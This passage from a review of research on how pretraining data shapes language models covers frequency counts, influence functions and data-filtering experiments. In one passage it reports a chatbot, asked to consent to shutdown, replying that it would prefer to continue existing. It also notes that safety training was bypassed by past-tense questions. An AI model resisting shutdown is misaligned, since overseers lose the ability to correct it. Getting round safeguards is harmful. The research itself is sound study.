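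The Pythia models had evidently learned to treat a string in much the same way wherever it appears. This matters because Izzo counted strings across the whole corpus, while the loss strictly depends only on how often a string occurs at the start of a training window. Pythia's training code cut the text into windows of about 2,000 tokens, and the model always predicted from the start of a window. Even so, the models matched the counts from the whole corpus better than the counts from window starts. They also matched equally well when Izzo counted strings that began one token, or 1,024 tokens, into each window.

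Another possible cause was the softmax bottleneck, a limit built into the last layer of these models. That layer computes a score for every token in the vocabulary from a much shorter list of numbers, 2,560 of them in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, so it can't produce every possible combination of distributions. Izzo dropped the rest of the model and fitted the best possible lists of 2,560 numbers directly to the counts. The resulting distributions were far closer to the counts than those of any Pythia model, so the bottleneck does not explain the gaps in this sample. It might matter more across a whole corpus, since fitting 84,000 strings is easier than fitting the roughly 300 billion predictions that a Pythia model makes in training.

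Chance also affects how a model differs from the counts. Izzo compared models trained on the same data in a different order and from different random starting values. At 70 million parameters, two such models differed more from each other than from the counts, on average. At the two larger sizes Izzo compared, they were closer to each other than to the counts, so retraining a larger model would mostly reproduce its differences from the counts.

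Puzzlingly, the models match some strings badly even though these occur more than 10,000 times, which makes their counts reliable. An example is a line of program code that declares a variable and stops just before the variable's name. It occurs 14,151 times with many different names after it, and the distance was 0.79. Among frequent strings, the distance tended to be larger when the continuations were more varied (a correlation of 0.81 for the 12-billion-parameter model). The models matched longer strings better, and Izzo suspects that the architecture is responsible.

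These results cover only base models, which have had no post-training, and the largest of them has about a thirtieth as many parameters as the largest K2-Horizon model. They also cover only strings that occur in the training data, and few strings of 20 tokens or more occur there more than once. The results therefore don't apply to most of what people type into a chatbot, or to most of what it writes back, since each new token makes the string longer.

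Liu and colleagues predicted the next token after a new string using only the longest part of its ending that occurs in the corpus. In *Infini-gram*, this method gave the actual next token a probability above one half for 47% of the tokens in human-written documents, against 29% for a method that uses at most the four previous tokens. Liu's method was good at finishing long words and stock phrases but poor at facts, and it sometimes chose completely irrelevant words when used to help a model write. Izzo left it out because nothing in training pushes a model towards the method's predictions.

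Counts have also had some success with a second family of models, OLMo 2. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) counted how often each verb tense appears with each year in the training data, and found that the 1- and 7-billion-parameter models' choices of tense were closer to those counts than to random baselines.

### Frequency and accuracy

A question that appears nowhere in the training data may still be about people, places or numbers that appear there often. Researchers have therefore counted how often a subject appears in the data and compared that count with how accurately a model answers questions about it.

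Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tried this with arithmetic. They asked GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on The Pile, to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers up to 50. With two worked examples in the prompt, it got 35.9% of the answers right, but its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of the numbers than for the least frequent tenth. For addition, which the model did much better, the gap was 16.8 points. With eight examples in the prompt, the gap disappeared for converting decades to years, which only requires writing a zero at the end. Even the rarer numbers occur millions of times in The Pile.

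*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a factual question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where the poet Dante was born. As the number of such documents rose from 10 to 10,000, the accuracy of the largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% to over 55%. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the improvement was so slow that the researchers extrapolated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on them.

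In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in 34 models that classify, retrieve or generate images. They counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as particular animals, occurred in the training images and captions. Each tenfold increase in a concept's count brought the same improvement in performance. Common concepts might have done well only because the training data held near-copies of the test images, so they removed the 50 million training images most like the test images, and the pattern remained.

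More recent findings are mostly similar. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy falls non-linearly as facts become rarer. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites studies in which the gap between common and rare facts persists in larger models.

How often a fact appears in the training text does not fully determine whether a model learns it. *LMEnt* (2025) followed a 1-billion-parameter model through training and compared the facts it learned and forgot in each interval with the text it had just been trained on. The model forgot some facts that had come up over a thousand times in an interval, and learned some that had come up ten times or fewer. One possible reason is that a model can pick up a fact, or make an educated guess at it, from text that never states it, as *From Data to Knowledge* (2025)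 notes. That study therefore measures how recall changes with the number of exposures, instead of looking for one point at which a model has learned a fact.

### Why the correlation can mislead

Frequent facts differ from rare ones in other ways that could affect accuracy. The most common numbers below 100 probably include many small or round ones, such as 2, 10 and 50, which are easy to multiply. Razeghi and colleagues say they make no causal claim and may have missed such factors.

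*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines questions such as which of two countries is larger. In OLMo 2's training data, larger countries tend to get more mentions (the logarithms of area and mentions have a correlation of 0.62). A model that always picked the country with more mentions would therefore score better than chance without any information about area, and someone who looked only at its score might think it had learned some geography. But it would pick France over Brazil, which is 15 times larger, because France has about 212 million mentions and Brazil 67 million.

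Corpora also resemble one another. Kandpal and colleagues counted the relevant documents for each question in five corpora and compared the rankings. The correlation was 0.97 between The Pile and the English part of ROOTS, which BLOOM was trained on, so counts from The Pile would predict BLOOM's accuracy almost as well as counts from its own data. This similarity helps people who study closed models. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) used a public corpus as a substitute to test 32 models, most of them with undisclosed data, and describes the results in its limitations section as associations only. But the similarity also makes a correlation between counts and accuracy weak evidence that a model's own data produced its behaviour, because the counts may just reflect how well known a fact is.

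Comparing models that learned from different corpora doesn't remove the problem. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports on models of 3.36 billion parameters, each trained on 60 billion tokens from one corpus. On a school science test, the scores were 73.7 for FineWeb-Edu, 70.2 for DCLM and 60.8 for C4. The corpora rank in the same order by how closely their word frequencies fit the test's, but the gaps in fit don't match the gaps in score. FineWeb-Edu fits better than DCLM by 0.35 bits per word and scores 3.5 points higher, while DCLM fits better than C4 by only 0.10 bits and scores 9.4 points higher. Some other difference between the corpora must also affect the scores, such as how clearly their pages explain science.

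### From correlation to cause

The simplest rival explanation is that questions about rare facts are harder. Kandpal and colleagues tested this by having people answer the questions with the relevant text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the reverse of the models' pattern. This is evidence against that explanation, but it isn't decisive, because finding an answer on a page is a different task from recalling it.

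Another approach is to adjust for such differences statistically. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about frequent facts, 80 of them easy, and 100 about rare facts, 20 of them easy. On easy questions it gets 90% right for frequent facts and 80% for rare ones; on hard questions it gets 50% and 40%. Overall it scores 82% on frequent facts and 48% on rare ones, a gap of 34 points. But among questions of equal difficulty the gap is only 10 points, and the rest comes from the mix of easy and hard questions. The general formula is

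P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) P(z)

where Y is the outcome, do(X) means setting X by intervention, and z runs over the values of the confounder, here difficulty. In words, work out the result at each level of difficulty, then average using the same mix of levels for frequent and rare facts.

In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) applied this formula to three shortcuts that a model might use to complete a sentence such as "Barack Obama was born in". The model might repeat a sentence from its training data, choose the place that most often follows "was born in", or choose the place that most often appears with Obama, which is Chicago. They found significant effects of these shortcuts across 32 models, without retraining any of them. But the formula corrects only for confounders that researchers include.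 Elazar and colleagues agreed on their diagram of what affects what through discussion, and the estimates could be wrong if they left out an important factor.

Changing the data and retraining avoids that assumption. Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, and another on C4 without the documents relevant to a selection of questions. The second model was much less accurate on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Accuracy fell little on the others, which the first model had mostly got wrong anyway. This is good evidence that the documents mattered, but removing them cut about 30% of C4, including a great deal of other text.

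Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made much smaller changes. They took early checkpoints of OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and chose facts that each model would learn in the next few hundred training steps. In the text for those steps, they replaced every document that mentioned both the subject and the object of one of the facts, such as France and Paris, and then repeated that stretch of training. This changed between 0.5% and 4.7% of the documents. The models learned fewer of the chosen facts, while their accuracy on other facts hardly changed. Moving such documents into an earlier stretch also made models learn facts sooner.

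The effect was only partial, since without these documents the models still scored 31 to 67 percentage points higher than they would have by always giving the most common answer. To stop the learning completely, Nadkarni and colleagues had to replace every document that mentioned either the subject or the object, 17% to 44% of the text. A model may have learned part of a fact earlier, or pieced it together from several documents that each mention only one of the two names. The experiment also covers only brief stretches near the start of training, so the effect on a finished model could differ.

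Chan and colleagues tested how the number of times countries appear in training text affects a model's answers about which country is larger. They trained small models of 163 million parameters on ordinary text plus a few example comparisons. Early in training, the models tended to name the country mentioned more often. They then tended to choose by position in the question, such as always naming the first country, and later began to choose the larger country. When the researchers selected text that mentioned all countries about equally often, the early preference for frequently mentioned countries became much weaker, and the models learned the right answers sooner.

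OLMo 2 models, which were trained on ordinary text, went through similar phases. The 13- and 32-billion-parameter models eventually learned to compare countries by area, but the two smaller ones never did. At the earliest public checkpoint, the largest model's answers depended mainly on the names' frequency in 15 of 18 kinds of comparison, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller or lesser item. The more frequent name is usually the wrong answer to those questions, so the model can't have been choosing it out of partial knowledge.

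Chan and colleagues say they cannot establish that the data caused the phases in models of that size. Even in the small models, the evidence has a flaw, because text that mentions every country equally often also covers different topics. For example, it has less about American politics and more about fruit in Madagascar.

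## Estimating which documents influenced a model

Retraining a model without each document that might have shaped an answer, one at a time, would take too much computation. Researchers instead try to estimate how the model would differ if a given document had not been in its training data, a method called training data attribution. Unlike a search for matching words, this could identify documents that influenced a chatbot's reply but share no wording with it.

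### The influence function

The main tool is the influence function. Statisticians have used it since the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017. Instead of removing a document, it changes the document's weight in the training loss very slightly and works out which way the best parameters would move. Let J(θ) be the average loss over N training documents, z the document in question and ε a small extra weight on it. The best parameters are then

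θ(ε) = the θ that minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Removing the document means setting ε to −1/N, which cancels its share of the average. At a minimum the slope is zero, so

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J. It describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The more sharply the loss curves in a direction, the less the parameters have to move along it to bring the slope back to zero.

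For example, a model might have a single parameter, θ, which it always outputs as its prediction, and be trained on the numbers 1, 2 and 6. If the loss on a number x is ½(x − θ)², the best prediction is the mean, 3. At θ = 3, the slope of the loss on the 6 is 3 − 6 = −3 and the second derivative of the average loss is 1, so the formula gives dθ/dε = 3. Removing the 6 corresponds to ε = −1/3, which gives a change of −1, so the formula predicts that the model will output 2. The true answer is 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2.

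The formula is wrong because it assumes a straight line, while the exact solution, θ(ε) = (3 + 6ε)/(1 + ε), is a curve that gets steeper as the weight on the 6 falls. In this simple model, the error shrinks as the data grow because the formula gives (N − 1)/N of the true change, which is two-thirds with three numbers and 99.9999% with a million. The straight-line approximation is therefore not the main concern with a large corpus.

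To get from parameters to behaviour, researchers choose something to measure, usually the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular answer. If f is that quantity, the document's influence on it is

−∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Training on a document would push the model's parameters in some direction, as would making a particular answer more likely. The document's influence on that answer is large and positive when the two directions agree, after an adjustment for the curvature of the loss.

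### Replacing the Hessian

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with a billion parameters, that is a billion billion entries, or about two million terabytes at two bytes each, and the formula requires inverting this matrix. The derivation also fails, because developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum and the loss may curve downwards in some directions. Researchers therefore use a related matrix, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which never has negative curvature. They also apply damping, which adds a small positive number to each diagonal entry and guarantees that an inverse exists.

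Older methods avoid writing the matrix out, but they may need thousands of steps for each answer, and each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient (the list of slopes for all the parameters). *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) uses a much faster approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and ignores pairs of parameters in different layers. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, so its part of the matrix still has a trillion entries. The slope for each of these parameters is one of the layer's inputs multiplied by the slope of the loss at one of its outputs. EK-FAC assumes that the inputs and the output slopes vary independently, which lets it replace the trillion entries with two tables of a million entries each, one for pairs of inputs and one for pairs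 of outputs. It uses these tables to find a million directions in which the layer's parameters can move, then measures the curvature along each one to correct some of the error from its assumption. In total, it stores three million numbers for the layer.

Most of the computation now goes into the documents, because each one needs its own gradient. Computing gradients for a whole corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One was to consider only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the question and answer, which misses influential text that is worded differently. The other was to scan a sample of the corpus for dozens of questions at once, which misses any influential text outside the sample.

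### Does the formula predict retraining?

Before these methods were applied to large language models, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) showed in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* that the formula could fail badly on much smaller networks. They measured the rank correlation between its estimates and the results of removing single examples and training again. Rank correlation is 1 if two lists put the examples in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

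They began with networks small enough that they could compute the exact Hessian. The correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a common training penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. For a network of 25.5 million parameters that classified photographs, it was below 0.15 for both test images they tried.

The way the check was done partly explains that last figure. Removing one photograph out of 1.2 million changes very little. When Basu and colleagues trained the network for two more passes with every photograph still included, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679, a change large enough that it would hide the effect of removing a single photograph. They suggested removing groups of examples instead.

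Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining to five sources, three of which accounted for most of it. First, retraining starts from the initial values, whereas the formula starts from the trained model. Second, the formula includes damping, which holds the parameters near their trained values, while retraining does not. Third, retraining moves the parameters partly because the first run stopped early, regardless of the missing example. The other two sources, the straight-line approximation and the shortcuts for inverting the matrix, mattered much less.

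They then defined the quantity that the formula does approximate, the proximal Bregman response function. It is the θ that minimises

(1/N) Σ D(new outputs on xᵢ, old outputs on xᵢ) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²

where θₛ is the trained parameters, xᵢ is a training example, D measures how far the model's outputs on that example have moved, and λ is the damping. In words, take the finished model and make it worse at one document, while disturbing its other outputs and its parameters as little as possible. For a simple network that read handwritten digits, the formula's estimates had an ordinary (Pearson) correlation of 0.98 with this quantity. Their correlation with retraining was 0.22 when it continued from the trained parameters and −0.55 when it started from scratch. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions give "accurate answers to a different question".

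This defends the mathematics well but doesn't help much with the original question. Suppose a few thousand early documents taught a model how units of measurement work. Without them the model might have developed quite differently, yet a small adjustment to the finished model might hardly involve them. Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against Bae's quantity, not against retraining, and acknowledge that they did not address how well that quantity reflects what happens in training. They expect it to miss large reorganisations inside a model. Researchers still use the same substitute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes the original formula as poor in practice and sets out Bae's version, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) uses that version to judge estimates of the effects of groups of documents.

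### Many documents, each with a small influence

Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to models trained at Anthropic with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest model previously studied this way had 300 million. In one test, a user asked a chatbot to consent to being shut down, and it replied that it would prefer to continue existing. For the smallest model, the passages with the most influence on this reply only shared words with it, such as "continue" and "existing", and one was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. For the largest model, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which Hal, a spaceship's computer, pleads with the crew to stay. Another top passage described a man close to death in a desert.

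Across many such tests, larger models drew on passages that resembled the answer more in theme than in wording. When a model played a role, the influential text mostly showed or described similar behaviour, which Grosse and colleagues took as a sign of imitation rather than sophisticated planning. That is plausible, but the chatbot itself was a larger model that had also undergone post-training. Their estimates concern how the chatbot became able to give such a reply, not why it gave that one rather than another.

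They also found that, in a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages had between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question. But each passage had little influence on its own. A score of 1 means one more copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7, and 0.1 means it would raise the probability by about 10%. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight answers they plotted had a passage that scored above 1. A single document is therefore unlikely to be responsible for answers like these.

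One unexpected finding was that a passage had almost no influence unless the words related to the question came before the words related to the answer. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", text that mentions the office and then Washington has influence, but text that mentions them in the reverse order has almost none. Counting how often two names appear together would not reveal this.

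### Facts and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to investigate whether models solve mathematics problems by looking up memorised answers. They studied two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and scored 5 million passages from the training data. For each model they used 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics problems, such as calculating the slope of a line between two points.

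For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential passages 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematics problems, the figures were 7.4% and zero. Passages that showed how to do the calculation were influential instead. For all 20 slope problems given to the larger model, the top 100 passages included code or mathematics for finding a slope. One was a JavaScript function that divides the difference in y by the difference in x. A passage that influenced the answer to one slope problem also tended to influence the answers to other slope problems with different numbers. Passages that influenced one factual answer mostly did not influence another.

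Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures from text and did not simply retrieve answers, but the evidence is better for some problems than others. The absence of answers from the top 500 passages is evidence against memorisation only if the answers were among the 5 million passages sampled, so the researchers searched part of the sample for them. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, they found passages outside the top 500 that contained steps of the solution, so the smaller model could have used those passages and apparently didn't. For slopes and equations, the only kinds of problem the larger model was given, they found just three such steps. Finding none in that model's top 500 is therefore weak evidence against memorisation, though the influence of the slope-finding passages is still good evidence that it learned procedures.

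Another doubt is that the sample, at 2.5 billion tokens, is a small part of the training data and could easily miss a rare document with a great deal of influence. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely for such simple problems. They also checked their method by retraining on fine-tuning data, where repeating the training takes much less compute. Removing the high-scoring documents reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy significantly more than removing the same number at random.

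Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched the full training set rather than a sample. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4 and computed a gradient for each of C4's 365 million passages. They compressed each gradient to 65,536 numbers and stored the results, which took 87 terabytes. Their method, TrackStar, adjusts the gradients for curvature and scales them all to the same length, because otherwise long, irrelevant passages tend to rank highest. It then ranks passages by how closely their gradients align with the answer's gradient.

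One test compared TrackStar with BM25, the word-matching formula that OLMoTrace uses to rank documents, on 5,415 facts. BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact. Its top ten results included at least one such passage for 84.5% of the facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. But TrackStar's passages had more effect on the model. One extra training step on a passage it chose raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for BM25.

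Many of the passages that TrackStar ranked highly do not contain the fact the model was asked for. When asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about an American professor also named Alemayehu. The model may have been guessing from the first name. For a question about a man's native language, one top passage gave only his birthplace, Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a sensible guess. Other results look like errors, such as an advertisement for a comics podcast that ranked first for the question of where Cadillac was formed.

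Such passages can help explain mistakes. When the model was asked which country Victoria Park is in, it answered the United Kingdom, but the test's answer was Australia. The top passage described Victoria Park in London, so the question was ambiguous and the model had a reasonable source for its answer.

This test does not show that passages which state a fact matter less for learning it. TrackStar has an advantage in the test because its score closely approximates the effect of the extra training step. That step also comes after the model has finished training, when it may already have learned the fact from passages that state it, and another one would change little. Chang and colleagues suggest that this saturation affects the most common facts. They also found that in larger models, and later in training, the influential passages were more likely to state the fact.

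Estimating influence requires both the model's parameters and its training text. Outsiders can't fully repeat Grosse's or Ruis's work because the training data are private. Chang and colleagues used C4, which is public, and released a tool for browsing their results.

### Checking estimates by retraining on subsets

Since removing one document from a large corpus has too small an effect to measure, researchers now usually test their estimates on many documents at once. For a common test, the linear datamodeling score, they choose a number of random subsets of the training data, train a model on each and measure how well it does on some task. They also add up the influence scores of the documents in each subset to predict which models will do best. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predictions and the results:

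ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of subsets and dᵢ is the difference between the predicted and actual rank of subset i. If there are four subsets and the predictions are right except that they swap the top two, the sum is 2 and the score is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

Every subset needs its own training run, so most of these checks use small models. At the estimated cost of training Olmo 3 Think, a test with a hundred subsets could cost up to $275 million. *GRASP* (Min, Chen and Li, 2026) used a model of 50 million parameters and a pool of 10 billion tokens. On five sets of test questions, the best existing method it tested averaged a score of 0.174, and BM25 averaged 0.051.

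The GRASP paper argues that adding up documents' scores is a mistake because documents overlap. If two identical pages each have a score of 5, the sum predicts a benefit of 10 from including both, though the second page adds little to the first. GRASP subtracts a penalty when documents would push the model's parameters in the same direction. This raised the average evaluation score from 0.086 to 0.360, but GRASP still picked the better of two subsets only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

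GRASP also got worse as the subsets came closer to the full data. On one set of science questions, its score was 0.516 when the subsets kept 20% of the data and 0.210 when they kept 99%, at which point the penalty no longer helped. Removing a single document would be an even smaller change. Min and colleagues warn against treating a score as proof that one document caused a behaviour.

Another approach is to follow a document's effect through the actual training run. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, examined methods of this kind. They ask what would have happened if the developer had left a document out of the one training step that used it and kept everything else the same. For a document used at step s, of T steps in all, the estimated change in the loss on a test example v is

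ηₛ ∇ℓ(θ_T, v)ᵀ [Π (I − ηₜ Hₜ)] ∇ℓ(θₛ, z)

where ηₜ is the learning rate and Hₜ the Hessian at step t, I is the identity matrix, and the product runs over the steps after s. The document gives the parameters a push, and each later step changes what remains of it. With a single parameter, a curvature of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each later step leaves 90% of the push. About 35% remains after ten steps and 0.5% after fifty.

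This question is about the model's real history, so it is closer to what most people mean by a cause. Answering it also requires a record of which documents the developer used at each step.

Deng and colleagues found that existing methods were flawed because their formulas assume the simplest update rule. Nearly all developers instead use AdamW, which sets the size of each parameter's step using running averages of past gradients. When the researchers corrected for this, the rank correlation between the estimates and the results of actual retraining rose from 0.480 to 0.842 for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, and from 0.330 to 0.665 for Llama 3.2 1B, which they fine-tuned on example instructions.

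Those are the best results, and they came from the smallest learning rates tested. With a learning rate twelve times larger, the corrected method's correlation for Llama was only 0.276. Errors also build up with every training step after the document, so the estimates are worst for text from early in training. Both runs were short and used small datasets, whereas pretraining can take more than a million steps. Without further advances, accurate estimates over a full pretraining run seem unlikely.

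Most of this work also leaves out post-training. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends influence functions to trace a fine-tuned model's output back to its pretraining data, but it checks the accuracy of its EK-FAC approximation on a model with only about 1.6 million parameters in the layers analysed.

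### Acting on the estimates

If influence scores identify what causes a behaviour, removing the documents with the highest scores should reduce it. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tested this on toxic language in *IF-GUIDE*. They trained a model of 160 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text and used EK-FAC to score documents by their influence on toxic replies. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that in this experiment, training without the top 10% of documents cut toxicity by at most 10%. Training without the top half cut it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

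Some documents scored highly because they shared common words such as "the" with the toxic replies, and others because of one odd token in otherwise harmless text. Coalson and colleagues therefore scored individual tokens instead of whole documents. They subtracted each token's influence on harmless replies and looked for clusters of tokens with very high scores. These clusters and the tokens next to them made up 2% of the text. The researchers kept them in the training data but penalised the model for learning them. Toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level, in models of up to a billion parameters, with little loss of fluency.

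This is the best evidence here that influence estimates can guide a useful change to a model. It is less clear why the second attempt worked so much better, because the researchers made three changes at once. They scored tokens instead of documents, subtracted the influence on harmless replies, and replaced deletion with a penalty.

Matlin and colleagues use this case to distinguish five kinds of claim that people base on attribution. The table applies their five questions to the earlier example of a chatbot that recommends the wrong drug dose.

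| Question | A possible finding | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | 40 pages about the drug have high influence scores | whether those pages would matter in later training |
| What might explain this? | all 40 give doses for children | whether the model depends on that or on something else the pages share |
| Does the explanation predict new cases? | the model also errs on other drugs with many such pages | whether changing the data would change the answers |
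| Does changing the data help? | a model trained without the pages gives the right dose | whether the explanation was right, and whether the change would work elsewhere |
| How do the data shape the model's calculations? | researchers find the internal steps that produce the wrong dose | which data to use next time |

A developer can fix the dose without knowing how the model calculates it, so nobody has to answer the questions in order. But evidence for one claim is often weak evidence for another. Matlin and colleagues also point out that removing a document, changing its weight slightly and replacing part of the training mix are different actions, and that a developer can't use an estimate for one to predict the effects of the others.

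By this standard, Coalson and colleagues have good evidence that their change to the data reduced toxicity, but weaker evidence about which property of the text was responsible. They identified the harmful tokens with the smallest model and reused that list for the larger ones, on the same text. Matlin and colleagues note that nobody yet knows whether the same pattern would identify toxic material in a different corpus, or whether an ordinary classifier could do as well for less money.

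## Experiments that change the training data

The most direct way to find out how some text affects a model is to train one model with the text and another without it, then compare them. If the training is otherwise identical, any difference between the models comes from either the text or chance. Counts and influence scores give weaker evidence of cause.

To rule out chance, researchers would have to repeat both runs many times. The effect of changing a dataset from D to D′ is

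E[b(D′, s)] − E[b(D, s)]

where b is how often the trained model shows the behaviour, s is the random part of training (the starting values and the order of the text), and E is the average over many choices of s. Few researchers can afford that average, so small differences between single runs deserve little trust.

### Costs and access

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, work out the computation for one run of a fairly small model. With P = 6.86 billion parameters and D = 550 billion tokens, it took

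8.32 × P × D ≈ 3.14 × 10²² operations

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. This run needed more, mainly because the researchers saved memory by calculating some intermediate results twice. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size on about as much text and put each run at roughly 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end processor. At $2 an hour, the rate behind Ettinger and colleagues' estimate for Olmo 3 Think, each run would cost about $40,000. Tice and colleagues compared four versions of the data with one run of each. Five runs of each version, with different random starts, would cost about $800,000 in total.

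Starting from a checkpoint and retraining only the relevant part of the run, as Nadkarni and colleagues did with facts about France and Paris, takes much less compute than repeating the whole run. But it answers a narrower question, because the model has already learned from everything before the checkpoint.

Anyone can train an open-weight model on additional text, but researchers need the original data to test the effect of removing text. Even an experiment that only adds text is harder to interpret if nobody outside the developer knows how much similar text was already in the training data. O'Brien's and Tice's teams both used DCLM, a public web corpus. Tice's team also used O'Brien's unfiltered model as their baseline, which saved them a pretraining run, and took their post-training conversations from Olmo 3's published data.

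### The case for studying training as it happens

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers too often treat a model as a finished object and patch its faults. When the image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the model was as biased as before. Biderman and colleagues want researchers to ask why a model developed a behaviour, as well as why it gave a particular answer.

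They propose three tests of progress, each harder than the last. Researchers should be able to predict a property of a model before training ends, and preferably before it begins. They should be able to notice and correct problems during training. Finally, they should be able to choose a property in advance and design training that reliably produces it.

So far, researchers can do the first of these well only for the loss, which they can forecast from a model's size and the computation available. An example of the third is an image generator that should show the same share of women in each profession as there is in the United States. Nobody knows what share of the training images should show women to achieve this, and matching the real share doesn't work.

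Research on memorisation is further along. The developers of the Pythia models predicted that a model would be more likely to memorise text that came late in training. Their first experiments found that order made no difference, but later studies with better methods supported the prediction. A large model's checkpoints are also a better guide to what it will eventually memorise than smaller, fully trained models are. Outsiders can do this work only if developers publish the checkpoints and the order of the data. Even with both, nobody can yet reliably predict which passages a large model will memorise.

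Biderman and colleagues respond to the objection that neural networks are too complicated for theory by pointing out that thermodynamics and genetics successfully use statistics to describe highly random processes. They also respond to the objection that preventing harm can't wait for a theory. They concede that quick fixes are often necessary, but point out that these fail easily. For example, people have got around safety training by putting a question in the past tense.

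They also concede that someone could predict a behaviour without understanding it, by fitting a curve to past runs. Their best example of success is the loss, which averages over an enormous number of predictions. A single behaviour may be less regular, and experiments on altered data can test whether it is.

### Removing dangerous biology

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model would lack knowledge related to biological weapons if its pretraining data contained little about the subject. They used another model to extract 6,178 technical terms from relevant scientific papers, then removed every document containing at least two of them, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main pretraining stage and 9.36% in the final one. They repeated some of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

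The researchers measured the effect of filtering with a public test of related but harmless facts, with four possible answers to each question. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the rest, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the filtered one 35.4%, where guessing would give 25%. In a harder version, where the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others, the scores were 36.3% and 24.4%, so the filtered model did no better than chance. Filtering lowered the score on a broad test of general knowledge only from 44.9% to 43.2%.

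The word list also removed a lot of ordinary biology, which might have explained the result. For another model, O'Brien and colleagues removed flagged documents only if a classifier also judged them relevant, which kept more of the text. Its scores, 35.3% and 25.7%, were almost the same as those of the model trained on data filtered by the word list alone. This is good evidence that the result came from removing documents about the dangerous subject.

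The researchers also fine-tuned the filtered models (trained them further on a small dataset) for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of papers on the subject. The filtered models relearned much less than models with safeguards added after pretraining, and most earlier safeguards of that kind fail within a few hundred steps. But when the researchers put a relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models could use it to answer questions, so filtering had removed the knowledge but not the ability to reason about it.

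The main result was predictable from the list of removed documents, but the result of a follow-up experiment was less so. The researchers added papers rewritten to contain false biology to the training data, expecting this to suppress the models' knowledge further, but the filtered models' test scores often rose. They suspect that even false papers made the models more familiar with the concepts, and so better at exploiting clues in the test.

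O'Brien and colleagues also doubt that filtering works as well for tendencies, such as writing insults, as it does for facts. Few documents explain a particular laboratory technique, but a model can learn a tendency from almost any kind of text. In other experiments, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to prompt into giving harmful answers.

### Text about AI

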